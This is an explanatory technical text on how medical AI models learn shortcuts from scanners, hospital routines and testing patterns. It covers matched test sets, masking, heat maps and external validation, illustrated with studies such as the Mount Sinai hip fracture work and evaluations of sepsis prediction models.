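A value near 0 means the diagnosis and the scanner depend on different directions in the embedding, and a value near 1 or −1 means they depend on the same one. Before comparing the lists, the method discards directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, keeping enough to cover 99% of the variation and at least 50.

The researchers tested the method on fetal ultrasound images, with a network that identified which of four standard views an image showed. A probe on its embeddings identified the scanner correctly for 77% of images, compared with about 42% for always guessing the most common of the three machines. But the similarity between the weights for the views and the weights for the scanners was low. The researchers then removed images so that most pictures of each view came from one machine, such as 700 of the 1,000 head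 images. The similarity rose, especially in a network trained to predict the view and the scanner together. With equal numbers of images for every view and scanner, the similarity stayed in the range found for unrelated tasks.

They also examined an existing model that predicts preterm birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. A probe could predict the scanner from the model's embeddings with an AUC of 0.77, but the weights for the scanner and the diagnosis had little in common. The diagnosis weights were moderately similar to those for cervical length, an established risk marker, and for pixel spacing, an acquisition variable. They were strongly similar to those for birth weight, but the comparison is informative only for variables that the probe predicts well, and it could barely predict birth weight (AUC 0.61).

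A high similarity doesn't show which task uses the other's information, and a low one doesn't guarantee good results on a new scanner, whose images may be worse. The method can also miss reliance when the numbers in an embedding are correlated. Suppose two of them have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the diagnosis depends only on the first, and the scanner probe depends only on the second. The similarity is 0, but the diagnosis and scanner scores have a correlation of 0.9.

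Developers should check what a packaged tool measures before relying on its results. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods and defines a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the embedding once the label is known. This definition covers whether the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. On artificial embeddings with no shortcut, three of the 12 methods tested reported one every time. Requiring seven methods to agree removed the false alarms, but agreement between methods that mostly measure presence still doesn't show that the model uses the information.

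### Building a matched test set

A more direct check is to test the model on a *matched test set*, in which diseased and healthy patients have the same mix of acquisition variables, so the scanner carries no information about the disease. The developer builds this set from held-out data and does not retrain the model.

1. Take all the diseased patients in the held-out data.
2. List the variables to match on, using only facts known when the image was taken.
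3. For each diseased patient, select the most similar healthy patient who is still available.
4. Check the result. A rule that sees only the matched variables should have an AUC of about 0.5.
5. Score the model on the matched set, and also on the same diseased patients with randomly chosen healthy ones.

For hospitals A and B, the matched set has 300 diseased and 300 healthy patients from A, and 20 of each from B. The site-only AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.50. A model that uses only the shadow has an AUC of 0.80 on both the ordinary and the matched set. The AUC of a model that also uses the scanner falls from 0.89 to 0.76. This is below 0.80 because some pairs of diseased and healthy patients in the matched set come from different hospitals, and in those pairs the scanner now adds only noise.

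### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known matched test in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai, and 779 of the X-rays (3%) showed a fracture. They used about three quarters of the images for training and the rest for testing, with no patient in both sets.

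The researchers turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers using a network already trained on everyday photographs. They compressed these into ten numbers that captured 68% of the variation between images, then fitted simple classifiers to the ten. The classifiers did better than chance on all 20 variables tested. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

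Badgeley and colleagues matched patients using Gower's dissimilarity, which can combine numbers and categories. For a number such as age, it divides the difference between two patients by the range in the data. For a category such as the scanner, the difference is 0 if the values agree and 1 if they don't. The dissimilarity is the average over all variables. If ages span 80 years, two women eight years apart who were examined on different scanners have a dissimilarity of (0.1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.37.

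Each of their smaller test sets contained the same 207 fracture images and about as many images without a fracture.

| Test set | Images | Scanners | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out images | 5,970 | 11 | 0.78 |
| Random controls | 416 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 9 | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent fall | 416 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital process | 411 | 6 | 0.52 |

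Hospital process means facts about the examination, such as the department, scanner, date and order priority. With all variables matched, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have been unable to detect fractures. Matching on age and sex alone, as most studies that match at all do, would not have revealed this.

The scalar data support the same conclusion. A classifier given only the hospital process variables reached an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve it. Patient data alone gave 0.79, and everything together gave 0.91.

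The study doesn't show how much of the model's performance came from the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues never matched on hospital process alone, and matching on patient symptoms also equalised the odds of fracture on the two most used machines. They think this is because hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different departments. Some later papers overstate the result. Cajas and colleagues cite a study, apparently this one, in which scanner identity predicted hip fracture labels perfectly, but the perfect score was for predicting the scanner from the image.

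The design also gave the model little chance to learn what a fracture looks like. The network received whole images reduced to 299 by 299 pixels, and only 572 of the training images had a fracture. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and counted a fracture anywhere in the image as positive. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers the classifier received.

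### A hip fracture model that passed

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on the predictions of another hip fracture model, from *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017). Gale and colleagues trained the model on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and measured an AUC of 0.994. In Badgeley and colleagues' analysis, the AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls.

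The result shows that a network can detect hip fractures on X-rays without depending on the matched variables, so the failure at Mount Sinai was not inevitable. It doesn't show why the two projects got different results, because they differed in many ways.

| | Mount Sinai | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with a fracture | 572 | about 4,900 |
| Input to the network | Whole image, 299 × 299 pixels | Hip only, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
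| Labels | Extracted from reports by a program | Surgical records and reports, with doubtful cases checked by a radiologist |
| Test patients | Emergency, inpatient and outpatient | Emergency only |

Testing only emergency patients removes one shortcut from the Adelaide results, because the model can't use department to tell apart patients who all came through the same one. Cropping the image to the hip removes markers at the edge, but not scanner noise within the bone.

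The Adelaide model also passed a matched test, but an easier one, because fewer variables were available for matching. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital's dataset did not record the exact scanner models, so matching could not rule out that the model relied on them. The model's AUC of 0.980 on X-rays from Stanford is better evidence on this point, although only 81 images were available and the confidence interval ran from 0.931 to 1.000. Passing a matched test does not make a model ready for use. The threshold chosen in Adelaide gave substantially different results at Stanford, and the model made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease.

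### Counting the same evidence twice

A shortcut can mislead a doctor even at a hospital where the correlation behind it holds. Doctors combine a model's output with what they know about the patient, so if the model has already used one of those facts, they count it twice.

The prevalence in the pooled data from hospitals A and B is 16%, or odds of 0.19. For a patient at A with the shadow, the model that recognises the scanner gives a probability of 63%, or odds of 1.71. A doctor who believes that the model reads only the shadow would conclude that the shadow multiplies the odds by 1.71/0.19, or 9, when the true figure is 4. Knowing that the disease is common at A, the doctor then multiplies 9 by A's odds of 0.43 and arrives at a probability of 79% instead of 63%. At B, the same reasoning turns a correct 7.5% into 0.9%, and the doctor might send a sick patient home.

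Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with *naive Bayes*, a method that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent given the diagnosis. They compared it with a *multimodal* model, which is trained on the image and the other data together and can learn how the two overlap.

| Data | Other data alone | Image model's output added by naive Bayes | Multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
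| Patient and hospital process data | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Double counting lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the image model's output still helped. But AUC measures ranking, and the example of A and B shows that the probabilities can be much further off. The simulation also relies on the researchers' opinion of how doctors reason, because no doctors took part. Real doctors might give the output less or more weight than naive Bayes does.

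Badgeley and colleagues don't see counting the patient's data twice as a problem for a model that acts alone, because nobody then adds the same data to its prediction. For a model that advises a radiologist, they suggest reporting separately how much of the predicted risk comes from the image and how much from the patient's other data.

### Breaking the link at test time

A matched test set removes the link between scanner and disease, and a developer can also build one that reverses it. Suppose a test set swaps the disease prevalences of hospitals A and B, giving 2% at A and 30% at B. Three models trained on the original data would have the following AUCs.

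| Model uses | Original link | Matched | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shadow and scanner | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Scanner only | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Reversal makes reliance easy to see, but it exaggerates the harm to expect in practice.

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tested how readily networks learn such shortcuts. The main task was to detect heart failure in 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a large hospital. They trained some networks on data in which a patient characteristic matched the diagnosis perfectly, so that, for example, all the patients with heart failure were women and all the others were men. They trained other networks on a similar amount of data with no such link, then tested both kinds on the same patients, among whom the characteristic and the diagnosis were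 unrelated. They repeated the experiment with pneumonia in two public collections.

| Data | Diagnosis | AUC, sex linked to diagnosis in training | AUC, no link in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure patients | Heart failure | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Sex was one of the easiest characteristics to predict from an X-ray, with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00. Age was harder in the respiratory failure data (0.72). After training on data in which heart failure was correlated with being over 63, the network still had an AUC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) on data without that correlation, so it had learned something about the disease, not just age. Jabbour and colleagues raised this to 0.84 by training the network on pneumonia, which had no link with age in their data, and then refitting only its last layer to predict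 heart failure.

The pacemaker experiment found no drop in AUC, but few patients had pacemakers and the error bars were wide, so it is weak evidence that a network would not use pacemakers in its predictions.

Jabbour and colleagues also scored the same predictions against a characteristic such as age instead of the diagnosis. If age and the diagnosis are unrelated in the test set, a network that ignores age should have an AUC of about 0.5 for telling older patients from younger ones. A high AUC for age and a low one for heart failure indicate a shortcut. A developer can run the same test for the scanner with little extra work, but the scanner and the disease must be unrelated in the test set. Otherwise, a good model will appear to predict the scanner simply because it predicts the disease.

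Selecting patients to create a link changes who is in the training set, which may itself affect the results. To avoid this, Jabbour and colleagues ran another version that kept every image and changed only the processing. They smoothed images of patients with the disease with one filter and the rest with a slightly different one, as might happen if two departments prepared their images differently. When a network could identify the filter easily (AUC 0.98) or moderately well (0.85), the link significantly lowered diagnostic AUC on test data without the link. When the filters were hard to tell apart (0.73), it did not. For the same strength of association, an acquisition trace does more damage if it is easier to detect.

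These experiments, like those in which Zech and colleagues changed how pneumonia cases were divided between hospitals, show what a type of network will learn from a given link in its training data, but not what a finished model has learned. To test that, the developer changes only the test data. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance in detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays from CheXpert and the NIH archive fell when images with chest drains were excluded from the test data.

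### Masking part of the image

When no metadata are available, a developer can hide the part of the image that shows the disease. A model that still predicts the diagnosis must be using something else.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mask of Truth* on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and 1,345 retinal photographs from Chákṣu, taken with three cameras. They trained a separate network on each of five versions of the images. One version was complete, two showed only the lungs (or, in the retinal photographs, the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye), and two showed everything else. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs or disc and the other was a rectangle around it.

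Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the whole rectangle containing the lungs blacked out still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A simple classifier that saw only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view scored 0.60. This shows that the rest of the image contains information about the label, but not that an ordinary network uses it. Networks trained on complete X-rays do appear to use it, because they did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs for all five conditions tested.

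Some of the information outside the lungs is medically relevant. An enlarged heart is still visible when only the lungs are masked, and fluid collects at the edge of the lungs. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read masked images. The resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in images without lungs, and one of them was an enlarged heart. The sample was small, but a person evidently can't see most of what the networks used.

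The shape of a mask can itself reveal the diagnosis. Networks trained only on the optic disc detected glaucoma with an AUC of 0.78, while those trained with the disc removed reached at most 0.58, little better than chance. This gap does not prove that the disc-only networks relied on the right structure. When the researchers slightly enlarged the masks of the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.00. These networks apparently responded to the size of the disc, which on its own does not indicate glaucoma.

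Masking also creates images unlike anything in the training data, and AUC may drop for that reason. It can't remove scanner noise, which is present in the organ as well as the background.

### Editing the image

Editing an image can change one feature and leave the rest intact. DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand when they swapped side markers between X-rays. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining* (Han, Žigutytė and colleagues, 2023) uses a generative model, DiffChest, to find the features that affect a prediction. DiffChest turns an X-ray into an embedding, and a simple classifier predicts the diagnosis from it. The researchers shift the embedding in the direction that raises the predicted probability of a disease, then generate a new X-ray from it. Comparing the two X-rays shows which changes make the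 classifier more likely to predict that disease for the same patient.

The new images often contained catheters, drainage tubes, wires from devices or the wire loops that hold a breastbone together after surgery. Three radiologists then searched real X-rays for the objects DiffChest had added. They found at least one in about 24 of 30 images labelled as heart insufficiency, 12 of 30 with fluid around the lungs, and 5 of 30 with a collapsed lung.

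This reveals candidates that nobody thought to record. It doesn't prove that a different classifier trained on the same data uses them. The generator may add a catheter only because catheters and the disease occur together in its training images. A radiologist would probably also overlook a change in noise or sharpness.

### Where heat maps mislead

*Heat maps* colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, and developers often offer them as evidence that a model relies on the right organ. They can reveal a visible shortcut. In Sourget and colleagues' experiments, one heat map highlighted a pacemaker when the network predicted an enlarged heart.

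A heat map that highlights the right organ is much weaker evidence. It shows where the model found a signal but not what the signal was, so, as Han and colleagues point out, it can't distinguish an organ's density from its shape. The maps for glaucoma highlighted the optic disc, which a doctor would find reassuring, but the network may have used only the disc's size. Scanner noise is even harder to rule out, because it is present in the organ too. Bender and colleagues' networks could identify an ultrasound device from small patches of tissue, so a heat map for such a network could cover the same tissue a doctor would examine.

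Plots of embeddings have a similar weakness. In the retina data, the embeddings of full images and of images without the disc overlapped completely, even though removing the disc had reduced the AUC to near chance. The two kinds of image share most of their pixels, which may explain the overlap.

Achara and colleagues try to make heat maps more reliable by comparing three networks over a whole test set. One is the model being tested, one learns the same diagnosis from balanced data, and one predicts the suspected attribute. The method divides the images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each network. It then measures how closely the tested model's ranking follows the attribute network's, after removing what the balanced network explains.

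For the chest X-rays in which fluid was associated with sex, this correlation was 0.91 for one type of network and 0.79 for another. It fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues added patients who did not fit the pattern, so the measure tracks the strength of the shortcut. Calculating it requires aligned images, a label for the suspected attribute and enough data to train a balanced network.

Reducing the influence of the suspect regions tests whether the map found the right ones. In photographs of faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender, this raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. On the X-rays, that network's worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and the other type of network's fell slightly. Achara and colleagues suggest that the signs of a patient's sex are spread over the whole X-ray. Scanner noise is probably spread out in the same way, so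 a method that looks for a region may be unable to isolate it.

### Which test to run

The choice depends mostly on what the dataset records.

| What is available | Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Site or scanner of each test image | AUC within each site, compared with the pooled AUC | Shortcuts within a site, such as the department |
| Several acquisition variables | Matched test set | Any variable that nobody recorded |
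| A test set with no link between scanner and disease | AUC of the model's output for predicting the scanner | Reliance on other variables |
| The model's weights and scanner labels | Similarity between the weights for diagnosis and scanner | Reliance through correlated or combined features |
| Scanner labels and enough data to retrain | Training with and without the link, and testing without it | Whether the finished model uses the shortcut |
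| Outlines of the relevant organ | Masking | Traces inside the organ, and misuse of the organ's size |
| Images only | Generated edits and heat maps, read by a radiologist | Anything a person cannot see |

A developer should first compute the AUC within each site, which takes minutes, and then build the matched test set, ideally matching on the acquisition variables alone, then on the patient variables alone, then on both. If the AUC falls only after matching on patient variables such as age, the model may be using a real risk factor. This is acceptable for a model that acts alone, but a doctor who receives its output needs to know about it. If the AUC falls after matching on the scanner or the department, the model relies on the circumstances of the examination, and the other tests can help identify which ones.

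If the dataset does not record which scanner was used, the developer should try to recover that information from the original image files or the hospital's equipment records before trying masking. If that is impossible, testing the model at a hospital with different equipment is more informative than matching on age and sex.

The number of diseased patients limits what any of these tests can detect. With 207 fracture images and about as many controls, Badgeley and colleagues could measure an AUC near 0.5 to within about 0.06. With 40 of each, the margin would be about 0.13, too wide to distinguish a modest drop from chance. The developer should calculate this margin before running the test, because finding no drop in a small matched set is not evidence that the model ignores the scanner.

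## Applying the checks to risk models built from patient records

Many risk models predict an outcome, such as death or sepsis (organ failure brought on by an infection), from a table of laboratory values, vital signs and orders rather than from images. A scanner leaves no marks on such a table, but a model can still learn from decisions about which patients to test, when, how often and with what instrument. These decisions are the acquisition variables of a patient record. In the hip fracture data from Mount Sinai, hospital process variables of this kind predicted a fracture better than the X-ray did.

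Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, point out that a patient record documents what happened and when, but not why. Staff sometimes act on suspicion, monitoring sicker patients more closely, and sometimes follow a routine. Hospitals tend to draw blood in the early morning, for example, and the timing of drug orders depends more on ward rounds than on patients' needs.

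```
sepsis → signs of illness → doctor's suspicion → test ordered
                            hospital's routine → test ordered
```

The record shows only the last step, so an identical entry can have a different meaning at each hospital.

### Timing against results at two Boston hospitals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information the act of testing carries. They studied 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 eligible patients whom two large Boston hospitals saw in the year starting in July 2005. For each patient and test they picked one observation at random, about 8.9 million in all. They predicted whether the records showed the patient alive three years after that year ended.

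Whether doctors had ordered a test predicted survival for 233 of the 272 tests, even without the test result, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of those tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

Agniel and colleagues then compared survival predictions from models that used a test's result, and any flag for an abnormal value, with predictions from models that used the hour and weekday of the order. For 210 tests, they could add the patient's previous test of the same kind, and the timing model also received the time between the two. For 36 of these tests, neither model improved on age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the other 174 (68%).

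Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival of 85.4%. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm even when the count was abnormal, at 93.0% for a low count and 91.4% for a high one. Few people have blood drawn at 4 am unless they are in hospital, and controlling for the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the link between test time and survival.

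These models were deliberately simple and used one test at a time, so the 68% doesn't mean that timing would predict better than results in a model that used the whole record. Some test results also vary with the time of day for biological reasons. Agniel and colleagues warn that a full survival model built on such data might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data.

### Fuller records belong to sicker patients

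Showing that sicker patients have more data in their records requires a measure of illness that doesn't come from the amount of data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used the class that an anaesthetist assigns after examining a patient before a procedure. Among 10,000 patients, those with severe, constantly life-threatening disease had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results in the previous year as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. Both ratios are adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis and procedure.

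A developer who keeps only complete records therefore selects sicker patients. In *Development and temporal validation of a nomogram for predicting ICU 28-day mortality* (2025), a study of deaths from sepsis in intensive care, only 911 of 13,717 patients had every predictor. Their average organ failure score was 6.3, compared with 4.2 for the rest. The selection also differs between hospitals, because a hospital that tests on suspicion loses healthier patients whom a hospital that tests everybody would keep in the dataset. As with the old and new scanners, inclusion then depends on both the disease and the site.

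The usual alternative is to fill the gaps with typical values and add a *missingness indicator*, a column that records whether the original value was present. This keeps all the patients, but it gives the model direct information about which tests each patient had.

### One lactate test at two hospitals

Lactate often builds up in the blood during sepsis. Suppose hospitals D and E each have 1,000 patients, 100 of them with sepsis. Lactate is high in 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. D measures lactate in everyone on admission. E measures it only when a doctor suspects sepsis, which happens for 80 of the 100 patients who have it and 90 of the 900 who don't. For simplicity, assume that suspicion depends on other signs, so that among patients with sepsis, and among those without it, lactate is high equally often whether or not a doctor suspects sepsis.

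| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital D, high lactate | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Hospital D, normal lactate | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| Hospital E, high lactate | 48 | 9 | 84% |
| Hospital E, normal lactate | 32 | 81 | 28% |
| Hospital E, no measurement | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

At E, 80 of the 170 patients with a measurement have sepsis, so knowing only that lactate was measured raises the estimated risk from 10% to 47%. At D every patient has a measurement, so the risk stays at 10%. A logistic regression would give the missingness indicator an odds ratio of 36 at E but could not estimate one at D. Pooling the hospitals gives a risk of 15% for patients with a measurement, which is too low for E and too high for D.

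A model trained at E and installed at D would give a patient with a normal lactate a 28% risk instead of 4.7%. Across D's 1,000 patients it would predict 367 cases of sepsis where there are 100. Its AUC would fall from 0.87 to 0.75, although lactate itself works equally well at both hospitals. A model trained at D and installed at E would predict too few cases. If the developer filled in E's missing values as normal, the model would predict 67 cases instead of 100, because it cannot use the doctors' suspicion.

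The site-only baseline would miss all this because both hospitals have a prevalence of 10%, so site alone has an AUC of 0.50. The hospitals differ in what a column means, which is a form of the presentation disparity described earlier. The equivalent check for patient records is a *measurement-only baseline*, a model that receives which tests a patient had and when, but none of the results. Here its AUC is 0.85 at E and 0.50 at D. A developer should calculate this AUC separately at each hospital and treat a large difference between hospitals as a warning sign.

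### Different instruments and different codes

Two hospitals can get different measurements from the same patients. Laboratories use different assays (chemical methods for measuring the concentration of a substance in blood), and wards may measure blood pressure with a cuff or through a catheter in an artery.

A constant offset in a measurement shifts every prediction that uses it. If a model multiplies the odds of death by 1.5 for each 10 mmHg drop in systolic blood pressure, and a new hospital's cuffs read 10 mmHg too low, a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a predicted risk of 14.3%. The ranking of patients, and so the AUC, doesn't change unless some wards use a different cuff.

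Random error changes the coefficient itself. If the device adds noise unrelated to the patient's true value, a regression on the noisy readings gives a coefficient of about

$$\beta_{\text{fitted}}\approx\beta\times\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where β is the coefficient for error-free readings, σ²<sub>true</sub> is the variance of true values among patients and σ²<sub>error</sub> is the variance of the noise. With a standard deviation of 20 mmHg between patients and 10 mmHg of noise, the coefficient shrinks to 400/500, or 80%, of its proper size. That is the right coefficient for noisy readings. At a hospital with precise ones it is too small, so the model puts high-risk patients too low and low-risk patients too high.

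The *calibration slope* detects this. It is the number that multiplies the model's log odds to fit the outcomes at the new hospital, and here it would be 1/0.8, or 1.25. A model moved from precise to noisy readings would have a slope of 0.8 and make predictions that are too extreme. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 intensive care patients from one hospital and found slopes of 1.18 to 1.28 for later patients there and 1.02 to 1.15 at 204 other hospitals. Changes in instruments, patients or treatment could all produce such slopes, and the slope alone can't distinguish between these causes.

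Some variables have no common definition. Pike left out ventilation status because he could not define an episode of ventilation comparably in both databases. He also dropped a standard score of consciousness because the hospitals coded it differently.

Diagnosis codes are worse, since they often supply the label. Kervezee and colleagues give the example of sleep apnoea, where the hospital needs the diagnostic code to get paid for the examination, so a patient can have the code without the disease. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a model on 3,905 patients at a Munich hospital and tested it on American records. The AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.69 for kidney disease and from 0.75 to 0.56 for fungal infections. The researchers point to coding rules, which require hospitals to code the pathogen in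 only one of the two countries, and to payment systems that reward different codes. They add that the codes alone aren't enough to determine how much of the fall comes from coding and how much from the patients, who in the American database were acutely ill.

### Sepsis and mortality models at other hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model. The developer reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) puts the pooled AUC in outside studies at 0.65, and results differed between sites far more than chance would explain. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The second version still raised many false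 alarms, and its performance varied considerably between institutions.

Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, tested separately how models perform at a later date and at a different hospital. They used the same software to train models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of three German hospitals, then put the models into daily use. The average AUC at discharge was 0.948 on old records and 0.942 on live ones. When they ran each hospital's logged patients through the other hospitals' models, the average AUC fell to 0.863.

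Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, trained a sepsis model on patients from Boston and tested it in Shanghai, where it performed worse. Antibiotics were among its most important inputs. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, and the study's definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, so the doctor's judgement affects both the input and the label. This is a simpler explanation than the one they suggest studying, that antibiotic use may contribute to sepsis. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, which could account for part of the drop in performance. Training on only a few hundred local patients brought the AUC to 0.92.

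| Study | Prediction | AUC at home | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Delirium, sepsis, kidney injury | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Chen and colleagues | Sepsis | 0.98 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Pike | Death in hospital | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Lübberstedt and colleagues | Bacterial infection | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Many mortality models have learned the routines of a single hospital. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) reviewed 84 studies and found that 36 relied mainly on MIMIC, a public database of intensive care patients from one Boston hospital.

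### Taking the measurement pattern out

None of these falls shows that testing patterns caused them. To show that, a researcher has to build the same model with and without those patterns, as Pike did. His first model used the latest values of each measurement, the second added trends and variability, and the third added how often and when staff took the measurements. He trained all three on MIMIC patients and tested them on later patients from the same hospital and on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals.

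| Model uses | AUC, same hospital | AUC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends and testing pattern | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends helped at every hospital. Testing patterns helped where the model was developed but gave no clear benefit elsewhere, and they made the probabilities slightly worse when Pike weighted every hospital equally. The model without testing patterns also scored 0.05 lower at the other hospitals, so the patterns explain little of the drop in this case.

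Pike also ran the comparison in the other direction, training models on the 204-hospital database. Testing patterns improved their predictions in hospitals they had not seen and in Boston, even after he cut the training set to the size of the Boston one. A plausible explanation is that models trained on more varied testing routines may learn the part of the pattern that holds generally, but other differences between the databases could also explain the result.

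In another experiment he used the same patients but deleted measurements at random from the test records, as if staff had tested less often. With complete records, the model that used testing patterns predicted better than the one that didn't. With half the measurements left, this advantage almost disappeared, and with a quarter left, the model that used testing patterns did worse. Retraining on equally sparse records restored its advantage. Random deletion is cruder than any real change in practice, because doctors cut the tests they consider least useful.

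As a measurement-only baseline, Lübberstedt and colleagues gave a model only the number of measurements and the period they covered. Its average AUC was 0.649, against 0.734 for the full model. When they shuffled which laboratory test went into which input column, leaving the amount of testing unchanged, the full model's AUC fell to 0.57. The amount of testing is clearly informative, but the full model depends mostly on the values. Using only 39 routine tests and averaging repeats from the same day helped limit its reliance on the amount of testing.

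Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only demographic and administrative data and first-day charges, with no laboratory results or vital signs. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full record. Charges reflect what doctors ordered, so a new mortality model with an AUC of 0.90 might add very little to what can be predicted from those orders.

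### Asthma and pneumonia

Some misleading associations in patient records come from treatment, and the checks described so far won't detect them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model, a set of readable rules, associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

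```
asthma → intensive care → survival
```

This link, like the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs, can hold at every hospital and survive an external test, and matching patients on their testing patterns would not remove it. The low predicted risk is correct as a forecast for patients who receive the usual care. But sending these patients home because of it would harm them by taking away the treatment that made them low-risk. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, class such cases as a causal problem that needs a study of the treatment's effect. Before deployment, a developer should ask which treatments follow from each input and whether the model's output will change who receives them.

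### Whether a model should use the testing pattern

Agniel and colleagues object to treating these patterns as noise. An order at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which the record often contains nowhere else, so discarding it loses information. *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025) gives a small example from an early warning score, where adding a single column for whether staff had ordered laboratory tests raised the AUC from 0.831 to 0.849. At hospital E, a model that ignored the pattern would do worse for E's own patients. The argument is sound for a model used only where it was trained, and the results from the three German hospitals suggest that training one model per hospital can work.

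It also assumes that the hospital's routine stays the same. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that starts to judge nurses by whether they tick a box for routine checks, and the box soon carries no information about the patient. If E began to screen every admission for sepsis, its model would start making the errors described for D.

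The more serious objection is that the model may only repeat what the doctors already suspect. In the example, E's model has an AUC of 0.87 overall, but it predicts the same 2.4% risk for all 830 patients without a lactate measurement, so its AUC among them is 0.50. These patients include the 20 whose sepsis the doctors missed, who would benefit most from a warning.

Yang and colleagues cite a test of this on the first Epic model. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when the evaluators also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, timed the Epic system's alarms. The median alarm came at the same time as the first lactate measurement in an emergency department, and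 an hour before it in intensive care.

The second Epic model holds up better, though how well depends on what counts as the first sign of suspicion. Its AUC range fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when evaluators counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a blood culture. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), under one common definition of sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the cutoff was the first lactate order but didn't change when the cutoff was orders for cultures and antibiotics. Excluding later predictions also changes which patients remain and how common sepsis is among them, so, as Yang and colleagues caution, the size of the fall doesn't measure how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions.

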